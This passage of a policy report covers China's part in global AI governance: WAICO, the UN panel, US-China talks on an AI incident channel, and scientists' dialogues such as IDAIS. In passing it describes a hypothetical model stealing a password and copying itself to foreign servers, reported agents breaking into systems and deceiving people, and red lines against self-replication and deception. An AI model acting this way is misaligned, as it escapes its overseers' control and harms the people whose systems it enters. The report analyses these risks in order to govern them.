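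### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN has two new AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is meant to give governments a shared assessment of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments compare policies. At its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, participants discussed the panel's early work. Yao and colleagues expect a fuller report and a meeting in New York in 2027.

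China supports both the panel and the Dialogue. The chair in Shanghai named them in a passage on the fragmentation of AI governance and asked countries to help them work. China's likely reasons are that developing countries are well represented on the panel, its usual partners can speak for themselves in the Dialogue, and neither body can order China to do anything.

Yao and colleagues, who are academics rather than officials, make the Chinese argument in more detail. They fear that rivalry between the great powers will produce incompatible rules and force smaller states to pick a side. They don't expect a single strict global framework any time soon, so they want governments to draw red lines around a few intolerable risks, such as highly autonomous systems escaping control or AI attacks on power grids, and let each country decide less sensitive matters for itself. They think evaluation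 methods, risk frameworks and incident reporting are politically easy places to start. If the Chinese government thinks the same way, the UN would be a useful place to agree on which risks to worry about, but institutions with laboratories would still have to do the testing.

Beijing wants UN bodies to have a larger part in governing AI, while Washington mostly wants to stop China from using such bodies and puts its own effort into selling American technology. According to Basu, diplomacy in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan amounts to little more than countering Chinese influence in international bodies. At the New Delhi summit, an American official urged the world to use American AI "from the bottom up", from chips to models. Washington has also cut its staff for cyber diplomacy and withdrawn from several international groups, including one that promoted digital human rights.

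China's enthusiasm for the UN has limits too. Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, notes that China prefers the parts of the UN's digital work that governments run. It is less keen on the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and campaign groups also take part. Basu goes further, writing that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN. That claim fits poorly with an independent panel of 40 scientists, but it is a fair warning about the Dialogue, where a large group of friendly governments could do much to set the agenda.

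### Does WAICO give excluded countries a voice?

Chinese scholars present WAICO as correcting an imbalance in representation. The podcast notes in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, credit it with strengthening the representation and voice of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was sympathetic, calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative and saying that "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

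The membership list supports part of this case. WAICO's nearest equivalent is the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an OECD-hosted group of mostly wealthy democracies. Only three of WAICO's 37 signatories, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, are full members of that group. WAICO may well be the first AI organisation outside the UN to invite countries such as Laos, Lesotho or Togo to join.

Still, all of these countries already have a seat at the UN, including in the Global Dialogue, but they lack chips, money and trained people. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. So WAICO's usefulness to its members will depend more on what it delivers than on who speaks in it. Blablová suspects it mostly groups together projects China already runs with individual countries. Supporters could answer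 that even a weak council gives the recipients some say over aid that Beijing would otherwise arrange with them one at a time.

Many developing countries have stayed out so far. India did not join, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained*. SESEC's list also omits Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to BRICS with China, and Thailand, whose prime minister spoke at the opening of the conference. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40 percent, and roughly four in ten of those people live in China.

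However, the sceptics underestimated demand. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing, but two months later dozens of them had. Basu's broader point may still hold, because a government can sign up for training and cheap models without adopting China's views on censorship.

### Does WAICO serve Chinese influence and split governance into blocs?

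Critics of WAICO think it could influence AI governance without replacing the UN. Caster argues that an organisation shapes what the world regards as good practice by training officials, convening governments and setting technical standards. Members can then carry China's approach into other forums. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its partners first, then coordinate their positions at the UN. Both believe WAICO would spread a model of AI governance in which the state controls information and individual rights come second.

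China replies that WAICO adds to the UN's work and does not compete with it, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported when the idea was new. The agreement gives this reply some support, since any state can join, outsiders can become observers, and helping the UN is one of the three priorities. But coordinating positions before a UN meeting would also count as supporting the UN, so the wording does not really answer Basu. Western governments also coordinate their positions in the G7, and it would be odd to call the practice sinister only when China does it.

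The commitment to respect sovereignty and "civilizational diversity" gives the critics more support, because a government that filters political speech can cite either principle in its defence. But the agreement, as SESEC describes it, doesn't require anyone to filter speech or adopt a Chinese standard. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or Chinese standards in practice.

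WAICO has no member from the G7 or the European Union. India's World describes the contest as being over who writes the rules, and Asia Times noted that big American technology companies stayed away from the Shanghai conference. But the members are not a closed bloc. Indonesia and Kenya signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe AI risks, which China did not sign, and Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Serbia, which Caster calls a wake-up call for Europe, wants to join the EU, and Georgia signed two weeks later. Joining looks like a way for most of these governments to get help from more than one side.

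Chinese influence may also spread more simply, through technology. Blablová expects infrastructure and models to spread norms more than documents do. Chinese open-weight models are cheap, and services that a ministry builds on one will inherit its behaviour, including any refusal to discuss certain subjects. The economist Alicia García Herrero, in the same collection, sees a weakness in this strategy, because nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can download. Chinese developers may win users around the world but still struggle to pay for the next generation of models.

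The spread of cheap, popular Chinese models could harm or improve safety. Blablová cites studies which found that some leading Chinese models are more vulnerable than comparable Western ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. As customers, WAICO's members would be well placed to demand better testing before they accepted a model, which could improve the safety of systems that millions of people will use. But most members have little technical capacity of their own, so at first they would probably have to rely on Chinese testers to check Chinese models.

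China is also the only member whose companies build models close to the frontier. WAICO could therefore help set terms for countries that use advanced AI, but it cannot settle anything between China and the United States, which develop most of it. China has to settle those issues with the United States directly.

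## What has China agreed in direct talks with the United States and other governments?

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a continuing dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Two years earlier, they had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these promises is legally binding, and none limits the models either country may build. An American official has also described a broader promise on military AI from November 2026, but China has not confirmed it. With other governments, China has mostly agreed on general principles.

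| Meeting | Result | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views | A joint text and a second meeting |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Any way to check compliance |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders agreed to start government talks on AI | A signed text on AI |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Washington proposed an alert system | An immediate answer from Beijing |
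| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A continuing dialogue and an incident channel | Published rules for the channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Xi called for coordination on AI risks; the US Treasury Secretary reported a pledge on military AI | Chinese confirmation of the pledge |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department sent technology specialists, who wanted to discuss the risks of advanced models and raised China's misuse of AI. Yang Tao, a diplomat responsible for relations with North America, led the Chinese side. His delegation protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

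The two sides issued no joint statement, and a second meeting never took place. Neither government has fully explained why. The American election, six months away, probably discouraged both from putting much effort into the talks. China also had little prospect of getting what it most wanted from another round, because American officials had said before the first meeting that they would not negotiate over their technology policies.

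Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so China clearly accepted it. The United States had already adopted the principle as national policy, but China had not clearly stated it before.

The statement covers only the final decision, so each country can still use AI to detect incoming missiles, assess an attack or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to consider a machine's recommendation would still be in control as the statement defines it. Neither side can inspect the other's command systems to see how much the human decides. Still, the two leaders ruled out the worst arrangement, in which a computer launches weapons on its own, and a later government that wanted to adopt it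 would have to break openly with their position.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Donald Trump's administration held no formal AI talks with China for more than a year and a half after he returned to office in January 2025. When he visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed to launch talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

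Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI when they met, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), which also noted that the advanced chips Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not shipping in September. The American think tank CSIS observed, in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, that neither government's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. Officials had discussed AI only lightly.

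Specialists differed over how much to expect. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, published a hopeful view that the summit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, was more cautious, referring to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. The talks began four months later, so the hopeful view proved right at least on procedure.

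### The first dialogue in New York

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, three days before Xi began a state visit. This was the Trump administration's first dialogue with China on AI. Several news reports called it the first between the two countries, overlooking the earlier talks in Geneva.

The Chinese commerce ministry described the talks more carefully, as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI was one item in the eighth round of trade consultations, alongside tariff cuts and plans for a trade council and an investment council. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase diplomats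 use when they have disagreed.

This arrangement has advantages for AI talks because the trade teams meet often, report directly to their leaders and have kept talking through serious disputes. But neither the US Treasury nor China's commerce ministry tests AI models or regulates their release. If a tariff dispute stopped the trade consultations, it could also stop the AI talks, even if those were going well.

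Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents at the meeting. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. Experts they consulted thought the two countries could work together on shared weaknesses, such as cybersecurity, despite their rivalry and American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen AI technology.

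### What the two governments agreed in Washington

Trump lowered expectations before his main meeting with Xi. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that he said of AI on 24 September, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), however, contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that American officials were meanwhile discussing guardrails in private, even though Trump rejected them in public.

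Late on 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel after all. China published its own list of results the next day. The two texts are nearly identical in substance, with some differences in wording:

- **The name of the technology.** The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents". China wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".
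- **The next exchange.** The White House said it would occur "by November 2026", and China said "in November 2026".
- **The purpose.** Both said that the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits.

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese list, published in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), mentions no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

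An American official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could use this difference to argue that the channel does not cover ordinary models because they are not "SI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human. The argument would be weak, because *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes the two announcements side by side, explains that the White House means artificial intelligence. A proper definition in both languages would still help by ruling the argument out.

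China listed the AI agreement seventh of eight results. It separately reported that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", which is distinct from the AI channel. Presumably, officers would use the military arrangements if an AI-guided drone caused a clash at sea, and the governments would use the AI channel if a commercial model escaped human control. Some incidents could fall under both.

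Beijing welcomed the result and called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). CBS News reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. That assessment seems to fit the AI agreement too, since the two governments promised to talk and to build a line for warnings, but not to test models, share results or hold back releases.

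### Shenzhen and the reported military pledge

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. This time the accounts of what they agreed about AI differ considerably.

In the Chinese readout, published in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". These were his own remarks, and the only new joint decision in the readout was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The readout does not mention guardrails, a military pledge or an incident channel.

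BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a firmer outcome, but little evidence supports it. Trump did say that he and Xi wanted to work together on AI safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). He also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A president can oppose global regulation and still want a few rules between two rivals, but "minimum guardrails" probably describes something Trump favoured, not something the two governments had worked out. BigGo itself reported that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

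The military pledge has a better source. Bessent, who had travelled with Trump, told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

However, Bessent described the pledge in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require human involvement when a drone picks out a single vehicle, while the second would let the drone act alone as long as a person had ordered the wider operation. Most military uses of AI that armies argue about would require a human under the first version but not the second.

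Either version would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and would be a notable step for China, which refused the last two multilateral declarations on military AI. But China has not published such a pledge, so the claim rests on an American account of a conversation. Xi's phrase about human control does not confirm the pledge, because he had said much the same about AI in general in his Shanghai speech in July.

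### Did the November session take place?

By 5 December 2026, neither government appeared to have announced that the promised November session had taken place, let alone published a result.

Bessent had set out an agenda for the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He wanted it to cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The session had not yet begun, although the Russian news agency Sputnik ran the speech under the headline *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* ("US Treasury Secretary: US and China launch new round of AI dialogue"; 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming.

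The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, also described the session as still to come on 24 November. His article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"; 2026), proposes that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is close to Bessent's agenda, so the proposal has some support in both countries. It would also be much harder than exchanging views. To discuss pre-release testing in any detail, China would have to send people who can speak for its testers as well as its regulators.

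The officials may have met privately, postponed the session, or decided that the conversation in Shenzhen was enough. The leaders could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

### Chip controls and the talks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to the advanced chips that companies need to train and run large AI models. The new measures also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier product. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own supply.

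The restrictions did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting, and the two were visibly friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, but also reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The restrictions may have delayed the November dialogue session. The timing fits, but no official has said so, and a meeting can be delayed for many ordinary reasons.

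Keeping chips out of the AI dialogue seems to have made the September agreement easier to reach. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation used an AI meeting to complain about export controls, and the talks went no further. In 2026 it agreed to a dialogue without getting any concession on chips. Since the AI talks are part of the trade consultations, China may also find it easier to raise its complaint under another agenda item.

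The separation of export controls from the safety talks may not last. TC260's framework counts export controls on chips as an AI safety risk, so a Chinese negotiator could argue that Washington has excluded a safety issue from the dialogue. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. That position makes it awkward for Washington to ask China for openness about its models.

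### What would a working incident channel need?

Journalists have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. A better comparison may be the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments wrote within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. China and the United States are both parties. The convention contains the five things that any warning system needs:

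- **A threshold.** A state must report an accident if radioactive material has crossed, or may cross, a border and could matter for safety in another country.
- **A sender and a receiver.** Each state names a point of contact that is always available.
- **A deadline.** The state must notify the others "forthwith".
- **Content.** The warning must include the time, the exact location and the nature of the accident, along with other details that help to limit the harm.
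- **A duty to respond.** The state where the accident happened must promptly answer further questions from affected states.

The last duty could go further in an AI agreement, since the country that receives a warning may also have to act.

The table applies the same five elements to a hypothetical case in which a Chinese company is testing an unreleased model. Overnight, the model finds a password in an engineer's files, rents servers from a cloud company in a third country and copies itself there. The engineers shut down the original in the morning, but they don't know whether the copy is running.

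| Element | What China and the United States would have to settle | Public status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Whether an escaped copy counts before it has harmed anyone | Unsettled; Bessent has spoken only of "serious" incidents |
| Sender and receiver | Which Chinese office the company tells, which office warns Washington, and who answers there at night | Unsettled |
| Deadline | How many hours China has, and whether they start with the first suspicion or with proof | Unsettled; Bessent wants warnings to be prompt |
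| Content | Whether China must give server addresses, file sizes and a list of what the model can do | Unsettled |
| Duty to respond | Whether the United States must confirm receipt, search its own networks and refrain from exploiting the copy | Unsettled |

The two governments have publicly agreed that the channel should exist, but they have agreed publicly on almost none of the details needed to make it work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes still found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have settled some of this in private.

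The threshold for reporting is hard to set well. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* mentions two recent American failures: an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June, and an Anthropic model that invented identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Neither targeted China, so Washington would not have needed to report them if the channel covered only threats to the other country's national security. Yet Beijing would surely want to know about failures that might affect its own systems next. A very low threshold would make serious warnings hard to pick out from routine ones.

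Open-weight models complicate the threshold further. The warning would have to depend on what a copy of the model is doing, because its presence on a foreign server is not in itself an incident.

A deadline measured in days, which diplomats are used to, would be far too slow here. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and could be copied out of the building in less than 15 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A warning two days later could still stop Washington from mistaking the copy's behaviour for a Chinese attack, but it would do little to contain the copy.

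The company in the example would also need to know whom to call. The CAC, the industry ministry and the Ministry of State Security would all have an interest in the case, and the commerce ministry speaks for the dialogue. If each had to approve the warning, the 15 minutes would run out long before it was sent. The United States has a similar problem, because the Treasury runs the talks while a different body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests the models. A single office with technical staff and permission to send a first warning would help either country. A safety institute would be an obvious candidate, but another body could fill the role.

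The new chip controls give a Chinese sender another reason to hesitate. A useful warning would include where the model was running. If it was running in a rented data centre abroad, the warning would reveal the kind of access that the United States is trying to cut off. The third country in the example, which hosts the copy and could switch it off, is not part of the channel.

A line is also useless if nobody answers it. After an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The equipment worked, but no rule obliged him to answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California non-profit that also works on crisis communications for nuclear states, give their sensible conclusion in the title of their paper, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need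 a habit of talking* (2026). Regular test messages and joint exercises would give officials some practice before they had to use the line in a crisis.

### Do the talks reduce risk?

The best argument for the channel is that it could prevent a mistake about who is responsible for an attack. If a runaway model on Chinese servers began to attack American hospitals, it would look very much like an attack by the Chinese state. An early warning would give Washington another explanation before it retaliated. The sender would lose little by giving the warning, because it has a strong interest in not being blamed. Bessent argued similarly in his November speech that the talks should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them.

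A government could launch a deliberate attack and then use the channel to claim that a model had escaped. The channel can't prevent this, but it would not make the lie much easier, since a government can already deny responsibility without one. A government that claimed an accident could also expect questions about logs and copies of the model, and would have to keep its answers consistent. The receiver should treat a warning as evidence, but not as proof that the sender is blameless.

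Leaks are a more serious worry. A detailed warning can reveal how capable a model is, how it got past its developer's defences and which systems are open to the same attack. The other side could use that knowledge before anyone has fixed the weakness. The usual answer is to limit the first message to what the receiver needs to protect itself, such as addresses and signs of the model's activity, and to leave out the method. This works for some incidents, but in others the receiver needs to know the method to defend itself, and the sender will have to choose between withholding it and sending a useful warning. Neither government currently has much reason to trust the other with that choice, so early warnings, if any come, will probably contain little detail.

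Critics in both countries also suspect that safety talks let the other country gain time. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage. After Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for tighter regulation of frontier AI, Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused him of "fearmongering" to give America an advantage. Amodei thinks that regulation requires cooperation with China, but also that the United States should prevent China from becoming the leading AI power.

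So far the evidence is against this suspicion. Nothing in the September agreement slows down a company in either country, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls less than eight weeks later. If China hoped to gain time on chips by talking about safety, it failed. There would be much more reason for suspicion if the dialogue moved on to requirements that developers must meet before releasing a model, as Bessent and Abiri both want. A country that really delayed its models for testing would then lose ground to one that only said it did. Each side would need a way to check the other's tests, because a promise between presidents would not be enough.

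For now, a more modest failure is more likely, in which the channel exists only in two press releases and officials on both sides assume that someone else has made it work. Experts were already discussing practical ways to run the dialogue at a Brookings Institution event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), so the governments would have some ideas to start from.

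### Britain, France, the European Union and Singapore

China's clearest bilateral text on AI with a European country is the joint declaration that Xi and Emmanuel Macron issued in Paris in May 2024. The two presidents supported safe and trustworthy AI, recognised that it brings risks as well as benefits, and gave the United Nations a central role in governing it. China also said it was willing to take part in France's planned 2025 AI summit, and it later did. The declaration sets no thresholds and does not provide for joint testing.

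Britain has no comparable declaration with China. The strongest statement on AI danger that both governments have endorsed still seems to be the Bletchley Declaration, which 26 other countries also signed. The British institute can examine China's open-weight models without China's permission. It would need an agreement only to see a model before its release or to learn what the developer found in its own tests.

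The European Union and China have discussed AI in their High-Level Digital Dialogue. At its second meeting, in Beijing in September 2023, the European side explained its planned AI law to a delegation led by Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who later attended the Paris summit. The two sides compared policies but did not agree on common ones. The EU may need an agreement less than the other governments do, because its law applies to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

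China and Singapore agreed in December 2023 to set up a digital policy dialogue, which covers AI governance and data flows and first met in Beijing in June 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads the Chinese side. Singapore also belongs to the international network of safety institutes, so it has working relationships with both the CAC and AI testers outside China.

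## What can scientists and testing institutes from rival countries do together?

Scientists from China and the West have met five times since 2023 to agree on what AI systems should never do and how governments could prevent it. Chinese and American security experts have been meeting for longer. It is hard to prove that either series of meetings has changed official policy. Government institutes in several countries test AI models together, but China does not belong to their network. Rivals can probably share testing methods and definitions at little risk, but the questions used to test whether a model could help build a weapon are much more sensitive.

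### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, whose founders helped develop the first meeting, now hosts the dialogues. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

| Meeting | Main worry | What the scientists asked for |
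|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Compulsory registration of powerful models, independent audits, rapid shutdown of dangerous systems |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments unprepared for a catastrophe | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
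| Shanghai, July 2025 | Models that deceive people | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks | Legally agreed thresholds for testing before release, national testing capacity |

The scientists at Ditchley Park wanted governments to be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from Russell's research centre, CHAI. No government could shut down every copy of an open-weight model that had been downloaded. The scientists also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

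In Beijing they turned the idea of red lines into a list, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
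- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, signed this list, so it had some support in Chinese industry as well as in universities. But words such as "unduly" and "serious" are open to interpretation. When escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no international body was responsible for deciding whether they had crossed the fourth line.

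Six months after the Beijing meeting, the scientists called for institutions that could enforce such limits. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked each state to develop an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents, and asked these authorities to prepare a global emergency plan together. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. The scientists also urged states to fund their AI safety institutes properly. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, both signed, although China had no national AI safety institute at the time.

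Earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future problem. In Shanghai, the participants wrote that some models were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI interpreted this change as a sign of greater urgency in its *Special Edition* (2025).

The London statement is the most practical of the five. Its full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Bengio, Yao and Zhang: preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"). The scientists predicted that groups and individuals with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, and to put these thresholds into a legal agreement. They also wanted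 each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks. For open-weight models, they recommended filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, because people routinely bypass safeguards added later. Chinese companies publish many of these models, so this advice would affect them more than most developers.

### Brookings, Tsinghua and other expert talks

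The Track 2 dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) deals only with AI and national security. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds since October 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the founders feared an arms race in which each country misread the other's intentions and had no way to ask about them.

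The two teams soon found they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so they compiled a glossary and published it in August 2024. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Each side kept its own definitions, which at least lets negotiators see where the two disagree. The work is slow, but the two governments could use more of it because their planned incident channel still has no public definition of an incident.

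Other groups have concentrated on research. More than 100 experts from eleven countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical safety work, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems*. Two of the eight planning committee members, Xue and Zhang, came from Tsinghua. The topics in the resulting *Singapore Consensus* (2025) include assessing the risk of losing control of a model, checking that a system works as specified and monitoring it in use. Yao and several other Chinese scientists also joined Western experts in signing the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, published by NTI, an American security non-profit.

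### Do expert talks change official positions?

The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a government agreement that came out of unofficial talks. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team in the Brookings dialogue, said its participants had agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi then endorsed the principle in Lima. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and traced the progress on nuclear weapons to its glossary.

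The glossary came out three months before the Lima meeting, so the dialogue could have influenced the agreement. But the US government had already adopted the principle, and the two leaders may simply have wanted an agreement that committed them to little. The dialogue may well have helped Chinese experts explain the idea in Beijing, but there seems to be no public evidence that it did more.

The claims that IDAIS has influenced governments come from people involved in it. Zhang said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used its statements in writing policies and regulations, but he did not name a specific policy or regulation. The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials in Beijing, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists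 from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Official accounts of such meetings are vaguer. When the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton met Shanghai's Party secretary and a vice minister of science in July 2025, the Chinese readouts mentioned AI safety but no specific risks, Concordia AI reported.

Similar wording in official texts is also weak evidence that the scientists influenced officials. In Venice the scientists wanted countries to recognise one another's safety frameworks, and ten months later China's Global AI Governance Action Plan called for shared platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing. But Chinese officials could have taken the term from trade agreements, where it is common. The scientists' warning in London about power grids and financial markets came three months before a similar one in the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*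 (2026). After what Mythos had found, though, officials hardly needed scientists to alert them.

The lists of signatories are better evidence of a connection. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT, a ministry's research institute, and Hu Naying, a colleague there, signed the Shanghai statement, which endorses verifiable red lines. Both work on AI evaluation. Yet CAICT's updated safety pledge for Chinese companies, released days later, mentioned frontier risks without defining them. Wei and Hu may have had no say in the pledge, or they may have found industry less willing than scientists to be specific.

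Influence is also hard to trace because governments want it that way. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks let governments explore ideas with "total deniability". Ryan Hass, another participant, called the official Geneva talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations. Experts who already know each other's positions could help officials avoid that mistake, even if nothing the experts write appears in an official text.

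### The international network and its joint tests

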